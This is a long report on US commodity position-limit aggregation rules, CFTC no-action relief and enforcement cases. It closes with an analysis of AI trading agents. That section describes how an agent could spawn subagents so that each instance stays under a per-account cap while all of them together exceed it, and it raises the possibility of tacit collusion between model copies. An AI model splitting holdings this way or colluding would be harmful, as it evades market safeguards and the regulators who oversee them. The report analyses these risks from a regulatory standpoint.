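This exemption does not apply to physically delivered contracts in the spot month, so the pool would then have to reduce its position from 1,500 contracts to 600. The rule fits the theory of corners, in which separate limits are most dangerous just before delivery.

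The exemption for owned firms, by contrast, continues through the spot month. If the limit is a quarter of the deliverable supply, a parent and four exempt subsidiaries could lawfully hold contracts for more than the entire supply. They pose no more danger than five unrelated traders if they really do trade independently. But the protection depends entirely on the barriers between the firms, at the time when they could profit most from ignoring those barriers.

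Under a separate exemption, a passive investor in a commodity pool generally need not count the pool's positions with its own, even if it owns more than 10 percent of the pool. The pool's operator must count those positions. The operator's principals and affiliates must too, unless barriers keep them away from the pool's trading.

An investor that owns 25 percent or more of a commodity pool must also count the pool's positions as its own if the pool's operator is exempt from registering with the CFTC. Fund groups objected that such an investor often has no control over the pool and can't see what it holds. In 2016, the CFTC declined to reconsider the requirement because it had not proposed changing it.

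This requirement may soon affect more investors. In August 2026 the CFTC proposed a new exemption from registration for investment advisers that run private pools for sophisticated investors, according to Proskauer's *CFTC Moves to Formalize CPO and CTA Registration Relief for Certain Advisers*. If the agency adopts it and leaves Regulation 150.4 unchanged, more pools will have exempt operators, and anyone who owns a quarter of such a pool will have to count the pool's positions with their own.

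### Brokers, underwriters and legal barriers

A clearing broker may have authority over customers' accounts or run a program that gives customers trading advice. It need not add these accounts to its own if someone else directs the trading, the broker only supervises, and the trading decisions are independent of those in the broker's own accounts.

Underwriters and securities dealers can come to own part of a company without wanting to invest in it. An investment bank underwriting an oil company's new shares might fail to sell them all and be left with 15 percent of the company. The bank does not have to add the oil company's futures positions to its own while it holds the unsold shares. A dealer that acquires shares in its normal business is also exempt, provided it has no actual knowledge of the company's trading decisions.

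The 2016 rule also exempts owners who could break the law by collecting the information that aggregation requires. For example, a company that owns part of a competitor might risk an antitrust violation if the two exchanged details of their positions. The owner must show a reasonable risk of violating federal, state or foreign law. City ordinances and treaties do not qualify, but European Union law does. An owner cannot use the exemption if it already has the information, or if the law serves as a means of evading aggregation.

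An owner who claims this exemption has to send the CFTC a memorandum that explains the legal risk. Better Markets wanted a formal opinion from a lawyer, because the lawyer would be more accountable for it. The CFTC thought a formal opinion would cost more without giving its staff any more information, and it allowed the firm's own employees to write the memorandum.

Pension plans, index funds and lenders that acquire a company through foreclosure asked for exemptions too. The CFTC refused because defining each special case would be more complicated than filing a notice under the existing exemptions. It estimated that 240 firms would file 340 notices a year under the rule as a whole, at a total cost of about $1.1 million.

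### The notices that traders do not file

Traders have never had to file these notices as the rule describes. On February 6, 2017, eight days before the rule took effect, CFTC staff issued a no-action letter, a statement that they will not recommend enforcing a given rule. The letter suspended every notice requirement for six months. In August 2017, the staff replaced it with a letter that required notices only on request and relaxed several other parts of the rule.

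They renewed this relief in 2019 and 2022. Under the CFTC's *Extension of No-Action Relief from Certain Position Aggregation Requirements* (2022), an owner has to file a notice only if the CFTC or an exchange asks for one. The owner then has five business days to do so, and the notice need cover only the accounts in question.

The relief also narrows the conditions for independence. The ban on knowing the other firm's trading decisions applies only to derivatives trading, which FIA says means trading in contracts with federal limits. A parent may therefore know how a subsidiary buys and sells physical grain. The parent can also certify that it does not control the subsidiary's derivatives trading without saying whether it could control it.

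More managers and investors, including some advisers that are exempt from registration, can use the exemption for independent account controllers. The staff will not enforce the identical-strategy rule unless someone uses several accounts or pools "in order to willfully circumvent" a limit.

That last change makes intent matter again, after the court had kept it out of the Hunt case. As written, the identical-strategy rule depends only on what a person holds and how the accounts trade. Under the relief, the speculator with 8 percent of ten identical funds can ignore all 800 contracts unless the CFTC can show that the purpose was to evade the limit. An investor who spreads money over several funds will nearly always have another plausible reason.

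The staff issued the current relief, Letter 25-21, on July 18, 2025. Unlike the earlier extensions, it has no fixed end date. Ropes & Gray's *Welcome Relief CFTC Staff Extends No-Action Relief on Position Aggregation Requirements* (2025) explains that it will last until a future rule on the subject takes effect or traders have to comply with it, whichever is later. It still covers notices, owned firms, identical strategies and independent account controllers, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Extends No Action Relief on Certain Position Aggregation Requirements*.

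In a notice dated April 29, 2026, the CFTC said that "market participants do not submit the reports set forth in Regulation 150.4". It called its estimates of the time these reports take "hypothetical". If the statement is literally true, traders were not filing notices even on request, which would suggest that the staff seldom or never ask for them.

No replacement rule existed by then. In July 2026 the CFTC proposed rules on affiliations, but these concern links among exchanges, clearing organizations, brokers and other market participants. Markets Media's *CFTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Rulemaking on Affiliations* (2026) lists the regulations the proposal would amend, and the part that contains Regulation 150.4 is not among them.

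### The arguments over the relief

The trade groups FIA, the Managed Funds Association and SIFMA AMG requested the 2025 letter. SIFMA AMG is the asset managers' branch of a securities industry group that had sued to overturn the 2011 limits. In *No-Action Relief from Certain Position Aggregation Requirements under Commission Regulation 150.4* (2025), the three groups argued that requesting notices let the staff concentrate on the corporate relationships that matter most, instead of processing notices from everyone. Firms had relied on the relief for almost eight years. The groups added that because the limits now covered energy, metals and swaps, ending the relief would impose substantial costs on many more traders with "no discernible benefit" to the CFTC. FIA has since asked the agency to write the relief into the regulation.

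The relief leaves the duty to aggregate in place, so a parent that shares traders with its subsidiary must still combine their positions, whether or not anyone has asked for a notice. Exchanges also collect some of the missing information. FIA reports that a firm seeking separate limits under exchange rules must send CME Group a description of the circumstances and an officer's certification. ICE Futures U.S. also requires an organizational chart and a copy of the firm's written barriers. A knowingly false statement in such an application is a felony.

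The claim about costs is less convincing, at least for the notices. The CFTC's 2016 estimate works out at about $4,600 a year per filing firm. That figure would be out of date now that the limits cover more commodities, but 340 notices a year would have been manageable for the staff. MFA also argues that without the relief, managers would have to track positions across their affiliates. That is wrong for affiliates that meet the regulation's independence conditions, because the owner could file a notice and keep the exemption. The argument is stronger for the identical-strategy rule, since an investor in several similar funds would have to find out how many contracts each one held.

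The best case against the relief comes from the CFTC's own reasoning in 2016, when it rejected proposals to let passive owners skip the notice because this could make it easier to get around the limits. The CFTC also decided that relying on Form 40, a report in which large traders describe their ownership and control, was not enough, partly because some owned firms might not file it. If the staff don't know that two firms have the same owner, they have no reason to ask either for a notice.

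The CFTC dropped prior approval for majority owners and told its staff to monitor their notices, but within about two months of the rule's adoption, the staff had stopped requiring the notices. A parent can now wholly own five trading subsidiaries, decide for itself that they are independent, and give each a separate limit without telling the CFTC.

The trade associations say that "to the best of our knowledge and belief" the relief has worked as intended, but they represent the firms that benefit from it, and their letter contains no figures. In 2022 the CFTC staff said they would use the next three years to evaluate whether the relief was hindering surveillance. That is hard to tell without notices, because a group that wrongly claims to be independent looks like several unrelated traders until someone investigates.

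## 2010 to 2026: enforcement and surveillance

The CFTC learns about large positions mainly from clearing brokers, which report daily on every account that reaches a set size. In the fall of 1993, for example, the threshold for corn was 750,000 bushels, or 150 contracts. If one person controls several smaller accounts that together reach the threshold, the CFTC treats them as a single "special account". In one case from that period, a trader's special account included his own accounts and those he managed for customers.

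This rule defeats Arthur Cutten's method of keeping many accounts below the reporting threshold only if the accounts are at one broker and the broker knows who controls them. In 1993, a trader could have held 140 corn contracts at each of five brokers without appearing in any report, even though the total of 700 would have exceeded the spot-month limit of 600.

The reports also give positions at the close of trading, while the limits apply all day. A trader who is over the limit at noon and under it by the close has broken the rule, but that day's report does not show the violation.

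When two accounts appear in the reports, CFTC staff still have to work out whether they belong to one trader. Staff can require anyone with a reportable position to file Form 40, which asks about ownership, control and links to foreign governments. Traders fill in the form themselves, and some of their answers are wrong. In 2020 the cotton company Chinatex twice checked "no" when asked about affiliation with a foreign government, although its parent, COFCO, belongs to the Chinese state, according to the CFTC's *In the Matter of COFCO Corp. and Chinatex Corp. Ltd* (2022).

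Exchanges monitor trading and often help the CFTC build its cases. When the CFTC (2024) fined the trading firm Aspire Commodities in a natural gas case, it thanked two exchanges for their assistance. But each exchange sees only its own market and depends on firms to describe their affiliates honestly.

Brokers are supposed to limit their customers' trading as well as report on it. CHS Hedging was the broker for a Washington cattle business that had claimed hundreds of thousands of cattle that did not exist. In 2022, CHS Hedging paid $6.5 million to settle charges that included failing to set appropriate trading limits for the owner's account (Yatter, Vazova and Westphal, *How Selig May Approach CFTC Agricultural Enforcement*, 2026). This penalty was larger than any the CFTC imposed in the position-limit orders below.

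### Firms that the CFTC counted as one trader

NYMEX counted two Vitol companies separately until March 2009 because it misunderstood how they were related. Vitol Inc. traded energy and hedged physical supplies, while its affiliate Vitol Capital Management traded energy derivatives. In 2007, Vitol employees learned that the exchange was mistaken about the companies' relationship and the barriers between them. They didn't correct the mistake, and the companies put up only limited barriers.

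The CFTC's 2010 order *In the Matter of Vitol Inc. and Vitol Capital Management Ltd* imposed a $6 million penalty on the companies for willfully concealing information that NYMEX needed to decide whether to combine their positions. The CFTC did not allege that the combined position had exceeded a limit.

From February 2011 to January 2013, cocoa traders at Olam International's London desk and Olam Americas' New Jersey desk could see each other's positions and regularly discussed the market. The New Jersey traders placed orders for the London account, and one of them supervised some of its trading for several months. The CFTC (2015) treated this as evidence of joint trading, combined the accounts, and found that together they had exceeded the 1,000-contract spot-month limit on six days.

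Olam's Form 40 filings had not disclosed that the two desks traded together. The companies corrected this in February 2013 but exceeded their shared limit again on one day in August 2014. They paid a $3 million penalty. Regulation Tomorrow's *CFTC imposes US$3m penalty for position limits violations* (2015) describes the penalty as especially significant because the CFTC was then proposing to extend its aggregation requirements.

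At Glencore, one "Head of Cotton" directly supervised the cotton traders at a Dutch company and the head cotton trader at a Connecticut company. The CFTC (2018) ruled that this put both companies under common control, so they shared one limit of 5,000 contracts. Its announcement mentions no exchange of position data between the desks. Two companies can therefore be under common control even if their traders never speak to each other, because one supervisor can direct both groups.

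Olam's two companies had also made 64 exchanges of futures for physicals with each other, and Glencore's had made 24. Exchange rules allowed these private deals only between independently controlled accounts, and the firms' own management arrangements showed that these accounts were not independent.

In its case against COFCO, the CFTC combined the cotton positions of several subsidiaries on the basis of corporate affiliation, citing Regulation 150.4, and did not describe who directed their trades. In November 2021 the group was short as many as 10,002 contracts, above the single-month limit of 5,950. The subsidiaries' monthly reports showed no cotton in stock and no fixed-price purchases that could justify a hedge. COFCO maintained that the subsidiaries had enough of both to qualify for an exemption and had filled in the forms incorrectly. If so, the excess was mostly a paperwork violation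 and posed much less danger than its size suggests.

Another part of the case shows that an account's name may not reveal who is trading. In April 2020 Chinatex wanted to buy 6,600 cotton contracts as a hedge, but the limit was 5,000 and regulators had denied it an exemption because its application lacked supporting data. Its traders built the position in the account of another COFCO subsidiary, which had an exemption. After Chinatex obtained its own exemption, two of its traders used the login of a trader at the other subsidiary to sell the contracts from that account while buying the same number for Chinatex. The average sale and purchase prices differed by 0.01 cent a pound. The CFTC treated these as wash trades, which look like real trading but leave the group's overall position unchanged. Finance Magnates' *US Watchdog CFTC Slams $720K Fine on 2 Chinese Firms* gives the combined penalty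 for all the violations.

Some cases are closer to Cutten's. Hedgeweek's *CFTC fines Andrew Daniels, Ed Taylor and Daniels Trading Group USD2m* describes rough rice accounts that should have been combined and that repeatedly exceeded the limits in 2007 and 2008. Someone also traded in an account in another person's name without a power of attorney. The CFTC (2018) fined Honouround, a Hong Kong grain exporter, $300,000 for exceeding the soybean limits through accounts it controlled at several firms and for failing to file reports.

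### Breaches under the 2021 rule

The first case under the expanded federal limits was against Challenger Life, an Australian company that held 874 platinum contracts at the close on March 30, 2022, when the spot-month limit was 500. The company also exceeded the exchange's delivery limit on two dates. The CFTC (2023) imposed a $150,000 penalty.

In August 2024 the CFTC for the first time charged a trader over positions summed across exchanges. *In the Matter of Vitol, Inc. and Vitol SA* (2024) concerned options that Vitol SA held on NYMEX and an ICE exchange on the price difference between two delivery months of crude oil. The CFTC converted the options into an equivalent number of crude oil futures and added the two holdings together. On May 17, 2022, the total was 7,484 contracts, against a limit of 6,000. Neither exchange's own data would necessarily have revealed the breach, since an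 even split would have put only 3,742 contracts on each.

Vitol's total exceeded the limit on three other days. In December 2022, its American affiliate held 771 live cattle contracts against a limit of 600, sold the excess when the market next opened, and reported itself. The group paid $500,000 for all five breaches. The CFTC added positions across exchanges but did not need to combine the two affiliates' positions, because each affiliate had exceeded a limit on its own.

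Aspire Commodities lost the higher limit of 10,000 cash-settled natural gas contracts per exchange because it held a few physically delivered contracts during the last three trading days. On December 22, 2022, Aspire was short 2,100 cash-settled contracts on one exchange and 2,500 on another. It was also short 50 physically delivered contracts, which reduced its limit on each exchange to 2,000. It didn't close those 50 contracts until about 9:30 the next morning. The CFTC's *In the Matter of Aspire Commodities LLC* (2024) counted seven such breaches over 15 months and imposed a penalty of $800,000. Exchanges had already taken four actions against Aspire over their own position limits since October 2016.

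Merrill Lynch Commodities, a swap dealer, had an automatic alert for positions near the limit, but the alert was set up as if every exemption the firm held applied to every position. If a trader took a position for a purpose the exemption didn't cover, the system gave no warning until the total approached the higher, exempt level. In March and April 2023 the firm exceeded the limit on natural gas contracts by between 200 and nearly 1,000 contracts. The CFTC's *In the Matter of Merrill Lynch Commodities, Inc* (2024) imposed a $1.5 million penalty, which also covered the failure to supervise.

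The CFTC did not have to prove intent in any of these limit violations, and its 2024 orders still cite the Hunt soybean ruling on this point. The table lists the main orders, and the text below covers two others.

| Order | Limit in contracts | Position held | Duration | Penalty | Was aggregation at issue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitol, 2010 | No limit breach charged | Not given | 2007 to March 2009 | $6 million | Yes, two affiliates |
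| Ge and Sheenson, 2012 | Soybean oil, 6,500 | 6,850 | One day cited, plus a cotton breach | $500,000, plus $1 million in disgorgement | Not for soybean oil |
| Olam, 2015 | Cocoa, 1,000 | Over 1,000 | Seven days, 2011 to 2014 | $3 million | Yes, two affiliates |
| Glencore, 2018 | Cotton, 5,000 | Over 5,000 | Multiple days in four months | $2 million | Yes, two affiliates |
| ARMKAT, 2019 | Soybean oil, 540; soybean meal, 720 | 900; 875 | One day each | $140,000 | No |
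| COFCO, 2022 | Cotton, 5,000, later 5,950 | Up to 6,980, later 10,002 | Almost every trading day in two months | $720,000 | Yes, several subsidiaries |
| Challenger Life, 2023 | Platinum, 500 | 874 | One day cited | $150,000 | No |
| Vitol, 2024 | Crude oil, 6,000 or 5,000; live cattle, 600 | Up to 7,484; 771 | Four days; one day | $500,000 | Across exchanges only |
| Aspire, 2024 | Natural gas, 2,000 per exchange | 2,100 and 2,500 in the example given | Seven breaches in 15 months | $800,000 | No |
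| Merrill Lynch Commodities, 2024 | Natural gas, 2,000 | Over 2,200 to nearly 3,000 | Certain days in March and April 2023 | $1.5 million | No |

The three largest penalties all involved affiliates that had wrongly appeared independent. But Olam and Glencore also paid for improper trades and inaccurate forms, so this doesn't prove that the CFTC punishes hidden links more severely than large positions. Size alone clearly doesn't determine the penalty, since Vitol was as much as 2,091 contracts over the crude oil limit in 2022 and paid a third of what Merrill did for an excess less than half as large.

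### What a breach costs and what it can earn

Exchanges also punish breaches of their own limits. On January 28, 2026, a retail trader held the equivalent of 332.7 feeder cattle contracts on CME, 32.7 over the spot-month limit. The trader sold the excess the next day at a profit of $20,350. FX News Group's *CME Group fines retail trader for alleged position limit violations* reports that CME took the profit and fined the trader $15,000.

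Because the gain in this case is known, we can calculate how likely detection must be to make a breach unprofitable. A trader certain of the same profit would come out ahead on average unless the chance of getting caught was above 58 percent (the $20,350 profit divided by the $35,350 total payment). Weidong Ge and Sheenson Investments, the trading company he controlled, surrendered $1 million and paid a $500,000 penalty, according to the CFTC (2012). If the $1 million was the whole gain, the same calculation gives a 67 percent chance of getting caught.

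Few traders can be that certain. Someone who can't predict the price gains nothing on average from extra contracts and still bears any losses, so even a small fine makes a deliberate breach not worth the risk. The penalties therefore work best at deterring carelessness and are weak against a trader who expects to move the price, who has good reason to expect a profit.

For the other orders, an ordinary price change could have earned as much on the excess contracts as the penalty took away. Challenger's 374 extra platinum contracts covered 18,700 ounces, so a rise of $8 an ounce, when platinum cost roughly $1,000, would have earned $150,000, the amount of its penalty. Merrill's excess of almost 1,000 gas contracts would have earned $1.5 million, also the amount of its penalty, from a move of about 15 cents per million British thermal units. For Aspire, a seventh of the penalty is about $114,000,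 and its 600 excess contracts in the December 2022 episode would have earned that from a fall of two cents. These figures don't show that the firms made money.

The hypothetical corn corner described earlier earned $1.875 million, more than any penalty in the table for a single firm's breach. A trader who really cornered a market would also risk a separate manipulation charge. In 2023 the grain company Ceres Global paid $3 million over attempts to manipulate oats futures in 2016 and 2017. FX News Group's *CFTC fines Ceres Global Ag Corp $3M for attempted manipulation* reports that senior staff had built positions at or near the spot-month limit of 600 contracts and taken delivery. Regulators would not have found a violation from position reports alone, because Ceres didn't need to exceed the limit.

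The CFTC and an exchange sometimes both penalize a firm for the same breach. The hedge fund Elephas exceeded the position limit for wheat by more than 1,000 contracts on November 29, 2017, and the CFTC (2019) imposed a $160,000 penalty. CME had already ordered Elephas to pay $166,590 for poor supervision, which the CFTC took into account, according to FindKnowDo's *Hong Kong Hedge Fund Settles Charges for Exceeding Spot Month Position Limit*.

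Penalties have not kept every firm from facing another case. Vitol companies settled cases in 2010 and 2024. Olam Group, after its 2015 cocoa case, paid $3.25 million in 2024 for false or inaccurate reports about cotton sales. Both firms trade so much that some mistakes are likely, and their second cases differed from their first. Aspire is better evidence of weak deterrence because its earlier exchange cases also concerned position limits.

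### What settled cases leave out

Every order in the table is a settlement, so no judge tested the findings. Firms settle partly to avoid the cost of a trial. Most neither admitted nor denied the CFTC's findings, though Aspire and Merrill admitted exceeding the limits. The orders are good evidence of what the CFTC regards as common control, but weaker evidence of what a court would accept in a contested case like the Hunts'.

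The settlements also can't show how many breaches the CFTC missed. Ten cases could be most of the serious breaches since 2010 or a tiny fraction of them. The known cases probably aren't typical either, because breaches that depend on hidden links between accounts are harder to detect and therefore likely to be underrepresented. A computer can flag an account that closes the day at 874 contracts when the limit is 500. To find Glencore's breach, someone had to know that two companies had the same head of cotton, and the CFTC has fewer ways to learn this now that it no longer receives aggregation notices. Investigators could measure the problem by choosing large traders at random and examining who controls their trading, which would also catch groups whose reports look normal.

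Yearly case counts don't reliably show how often traders breached the limits in a given year. In 2012, when FindKnowDo's *CFTC Enforcement Action* covered a $350,000 penalty against the Australian bank ANZ, a commentator noted that it was the third position-limit case in several days and was "starting to feel like a trend". But at least five of the ten orders in the table date from September, the last month of the CFTC's fiscal year, so clusters may reflect the agency's calendar. Orders can also come years after the breach. ARMKAT exceeded its soybean oil limit in November 2016, and Mondo Visione's *CFTC Charges Illinois-Based Trader With Violating Soybean Futures Speculative Position Limits* (2019) reported the settlement almost three years later. With a similar delay, a breach in 2025 might not lead to an order until 2028.

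### The changes of 2025 and 2026

Caroline Pham, a CFTC commissioner, strongly supported the platinum case. She argued in *Statement of Commissioner Caroline D. Pham on Enforcing Federal Position Limits* (2023) that enforcement shows traders that "if you break the rules you will face the consequences." As acting chairman from January 2025, she moved the agency toward what she called a "back to basics" policy that prioritized fraud, manipulation and harm to retail customers.

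Pham's reason was that the agency had limited staff and too many cases about technical failings that had hurt nobody. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that by May 2025 the enforcement division had closed or otherwise dealt with half of its open matters, several hundred in all. It also merged nine specialized task forces into two that focus on fraud. Law360's *How CFTC Enforcement Shifted In 2025 And What's Next* connects the new policies with Pham's earlier dissents, in which she objected to a "gotcha" approach to enforcement.

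This policy suits position limits poorly because they are meant to prevent harm. Ian McGinley, then the enforcement director, called them "an important prophylactic against manipulation" in the CFTC (2024) announcement of the Vitol case. An agency that ranks cases by the harm done will put most limit breaches near the bottom, including those that would have made a corner possible. Kristin Johnson, another commissioner, argued in 2022 for heavier consequences when brokers fail to comply, and wanted the agency to consider more ways to deter them.

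In February 2025, the CFTC's enforcement division published its first table of discounts for firms that report their own violations and cooperate. The largest discount is 55 percent, which would reduce a $500,000 penalty to $225,000. Firms can now get credit for reporting to the division that oversees the market, not only to enforcement staff. A firm that reports still pays at least 45 percent of the penalty, so it would expect to save money by staying silent unless it thinks the chance of detection is above 45 percent, which means the discount works best where surveillance is already good.

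In April 2025, CFTC staff announced that the divisions overseeing markets and firms would refer supervision and compliance failings to enforcement only if they were material. The criteria for materiality are especially serious or prolonged weaknesses in a firm's controls, knowing misconduct by managers, and an unreasonable delay in fixing the problem. Merrill's faulty alert might not meet these criteria, because the firm updated its system and the order covered only about two months. But the policy is written for firms the agency registers or licenses, and most of the commodity traders in these cases, including Vitol, COFCO and Aspire, were not registered.

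In May 2025, Pham moved the market surveillance staff from the enforcement division back to the Division of Market Oversight. She had thanked the same group for its work on the platinum case two years earlier. The move could help traders resolve small problems with staff who don't bring cases. But if those staff apply the new materiality standard to the breaches they find, fewer breaches will reach investigators who can examine whether several accounts should count as one trader.

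The CFTC normally has five commissioners, with no more than three from one party. Five left during 2025, and Pham was the only one from September until December 22, when Michael Selig took over as chairman. He was still the only commissioner in early 2026. In position-limit matters, one person could therefore decide whether to reject a hedge exemption that an exchange had approved, or whether to accept a settlement. Decisions may come faster, but without dissents like those Pham once wrote.

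Selig told senators that he wanted "the minimum effective dose of regulation". He argued that regulation had raised costs for farmers and ranchers, and described a former client, an agricultural firm, that had spent much time and money defending itself over what he called harmless errors in its swap data. Yatter and colleagues note that he also promised vigilant surveillance in agricultural markets, and they expect the agency to use AI tools for this.

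In July 2026 the agency ended a reporting requirement in the area Selig had complained about. Traders Magazine's *CFTC Drops Reporting Requirements for Physical Commodity Swaps* (2026) describes it as a data requirement from the Dodd-Frank era. The best argument for ending it is that separate rules already make dealers report individual swaps. The old data also had gaps. According to the CFTC's *In the Matter of Cargill, Inc*, the grain company Cargill, which is also a swap dealer, broke the old reporting rules between 2017 and 2019 and paid $750,000.

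Staff who want to know a trader's total position must now assemble it from individual swaps, which could make the federal limits on equivalent swaps harder to enforce. The Vitol case of 2024 depended on adding up positions in two places, and staff would have to do the same for a trader who splits a position between an exchange and private swaps.

In October 2026, after feedback from agricultural markets, the CFTC decided to publish its Commitments of Traders report twice a week, with a delay of two days instead of three. According to Srinivasan (2026), in *CFTC to publish commitment of traders report bi-weekly after agricultural market feedback*, the agency's aims are timeliness and transparency. The report still gives only totals for groups of traders, so farmers can see that funds are buying corn but can't tell whether ten funds are buying independently or one person is directing them all.

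## Applying aggregation rules to AI agents that run as many copies

Splitting a position among accounts used to require other people. Arthur Cutten used the names of friends and relatives, and Nelson Bunker Hunt used his children's. An AI agent, an AI system that takes actions such as buying or trading toward a goal, can split a position by starting more copies of itself. Each running copy of a model is an instance, and an instance that another agent starts and directs is a subagent. If a rule caps only what each instance may hold, an agent and its subagents can together hold many times the cap without any of them breaking the rule.

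Some AI agents already start many subagents. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of accounting tasks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 started subagents in 89 percent of its runs, averaging 4.9 per task. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in about one run in eight. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Anthropic's coding agent by default runs up to 20 subagents at once, in up to three layers, and some sessions don't enforce that limit of 20. If a cap of 100 units applied to each instance separately, a main agent and 20 subagents could together hold 2,100 units.

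Several published designs for trading agents set limits one agent at a time. Sample settings in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) let an agent put up to 25 percent of its funds into a single position. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists limits on order size, exposure, daily losses and the number of orders. Such limits can protect an account's owner without protecting the market. *Prediction Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which models bet on real prediction markets, caps each model at 15 percent of its account in any one market so that a single bad trade can't ruin the account. Under this cap a bigger account may hold more, while a speculative position limit is the same for every trader.

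*The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) comes closest to the problem of adding up holdings. In its example, a company runs 50 purchasing agents that may each place supplier orders of up to $50,000, and it can tolerate $250,000 of unhedged exposure a day. The agents normally stay well within that daily limit. But if all 50 receive the same alert about rising prices and each places a maximum order, they commit the company to $2.5 million. The paper proposes a shared account that the system checks before any agent's purchase goes through.

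That proposal protects the company from its own agents and doesn't address cases involving several companies or hidden links between them. A search of recent research papers found no proposal to apply the CFTC's aggregation rules to AI agents, so the comparison that follows is this report's own.

### Counting one agent and its subagents

Suppose the cap is 100 units of some scarce good. An agent holds 10 units, and its eight subagents hold 20 each. Each of the nine instances is far below the cap, but together they hold 170 units.

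The agent directs its subagents, so a control test would combine all nine holdings. Whoever directs the agent would count 170 units and have to sell 70. Each subagent would count only its own 20, as an affiliate doesn't count its parent's contracts under Regulation 150.4.

The count has to include every layer of subagents. If one of the eight subagents starts four more, each with 20 units, it controls 100 units including its own, which is exactly the cap. The total for the person at the top is now 250 units.

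If one person owns all nine accounts, an ownership test also gives 170, and nobody has to investigate which instance gave which order. Under the CFTC's 10 percent threshold, three partners who own the accounts in equal shares would each count all 170.

An agreement test adds little within one group of subagents, since they follow instructions instead of making deals. It matters more when agents with different owners can exchange messages. Suppose two owners' agents agree to buy 60 units each, and neither owner knows about it. The owners count as one trader with 120 units if the law treats the agents' agreement as theirs, but as two traders with 60 each if the law requires them to have known about it. The Hunt soybean ruling left this question open.

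The last test combines accounts that follow substantially identical strategies. In the table, this test also covers accounts with different owners, which the CFTC's rule does not.

| Test | One agent with eight subagents | Two unrelated customers, same model and instructions |
|---|---|---|
| No aggregation | Nine holders, none above 20 | Two holders with 60 each |
| Control | One holder with 170 | Two holders with 60 each |
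| Ownership | One holder with 170 | Two holders with 60 each |
| Agreement | Unclear, but not needed | Two holders with 60 each, unless their agents made a deal |
| Identical strategy, extended to strangers | At least 160 if the subagents have the same instructions | One holder with 120 |

### A person who trades through agents today

The CFTC's rules already cover the agent with eight subagents, although they don't mention AI. Regulation 150.4 attributes positions to a "person", which the Commodity Exchange Act defines to include individuals, associations, partnerships, corporations and trusts. AI agents are not legal entities, as *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes, so they can't have limits of their own. The owner of the nine accounts has to count all 170 units. A breach requires no intent, so the owner can't use as a defense that they never told the agent to exceed the cap.

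A CFTC (2024) staff advisory on AI in derivatives markets is consistent with this reading. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in CFTC-Regulated Markets*, a summary of the advisory, gives the example of a fund operator that uses generative AI to prepare account statements and must still follow all the rules that normally apply to it. That example concerns paperwork, so extending it to position limits is an inference.

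It is less clear how the rules apply to a company that supplies trading agents. If customers choose the strategy and the agent carries it out, the customers control the trading. But if customers only deposit money and the company's agent decides what to buy, the company resembles a fund manager, who must count every client's account. A company with a million such customers, each long one corn contract, would then have about 17 times the federal limit of 57,800 contracts. The company might argue that the model makes the decisions, but the CFTC rejected a similar argument from an index-fund operator.

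The CFTC (2026) held its first public forum on AI and "agentic finance" on October 28. Its chairman, Michael Selig, asked whether developers should have to register, who is responsible for an agent's actions, and how regulators could identify the customer behind its trades. He said the current framework assumes that regulators can identify each market participant, and that autonomous agents complicate this (EconoTimes, *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents*, 2026). He also asked the industry for suggestions (Law360, *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*). EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026) reported before the forum that the agenda proposed no new rule.

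### Two strangers with the same model

The two unrelated customers in the table hold 60 units each. They have never met, but they run the same model with the same instructions. They would count as one holder with 120 units only under an identical-strategy rule that applied to strangers, similar to what Better Markets wanted for commodity index traders.

The extended rule becomes unworkable when a model is popular. If a million customers hold one unit each, they count as a single holder with a million units, 10,000 times the cap. To comply, each could hold only a ten-thousandth of a unit. No customer could know whether a purchase was legal without knowing what all the others held, and somebody would have to decide which customers held the excess units. The rule would in effect limit how many people may use one model for trading.

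Counting too little is also a problem, because the two customers may really be one person using two names. A control test would miss this until someone investigated, while the extended rule would flag the 120 units at once. But that rule would mostly catch careless evaders, since a careful one could reword the second set of instructions or switch to another model.

Running the same software doesn't guarantee the same trades either. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026), a study by the trading-agent company Hygentra, covers 2,627 positions over six and a half months. Two runs operated in parallel from May, and 31 percent of their positions overlapped in both asset and direction. This is enough overlap to worry a regulator, but too little to treat two accounts as one. The figure would be easier to interpret with a comparison, such as the overlap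 between two unrelated trading programs in the same months.

The extended rule would be better used to prompt questions, as an accountability level does. If accounts with the same model and instructions together exceeded 100 units, the regulator could ask the company that runs the model who the customers were and whether anyone controlled several of the accounts. Exceeding 100 units would not itself be a violation, but the fixed cap would still apply to holdings under common control or ownership. This would spare ordinary customers, but it depends on the regulator asking. CFTC staff can already request aggregation notices from traders, but apparently seldom or never do.

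There is more reason to apply the aggregation rules strictly near a contract's expiry. Suppose only 100 units are available for delivery, and two customers using copies of the same model together hold contracts to receive 120. If either customer sells, the shorts can close out the contracts they cannot deliver on. If both refuse, the shorts are as badly off as if one trader held all 120. The danger therefore depends on whether the two copies would both refuse to sell even if they did not communicate.

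### Whether copies can trade independently

Under Regulation 150.4, an owner does not have to count another firm's positions with its own if the two firms trade independently. The first condition for independence is that neither side knows the other's trading decisions. Subagents of one agent would usually fail this condition because they report back to the agent that started them, as subagents in Claude Code do when they return their results to the main session.

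Two strangers' instances could satisfy that condition easily. They share no memory unless somebody connects them, and neither can see the other's account.

The condition that trading systems be developed separately is harder to meet, because a model that decides what to buy counts as a trading system, and two copies of the same model weren't. A widely sold model might still qualify as an off-the-shelf program, which two firms may share if it doesn't let them coordinate indirectly, so the answer again depends on whether the copies coordinate.

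Two instances of a model tend to behave the same way, but they don't have the same information. Glencore's two cotton companies, by contrast, had a shared supervisor who could know what each one held. The CFTC has never had to decide whether to count two traders as one only because they tend to behave the same way.

### Experiments on coordination without messages

Researchers have tested AI agents mainly in pricing games. In the usual design, a repeated Bertrand game, a few sellers set prices simultaneously in each round, and buyers favor lower prices. Competition should push prices down to a level researchers can calculate. In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices above that level without any agreement, typically because each expects the others to answer a price cut with their own.

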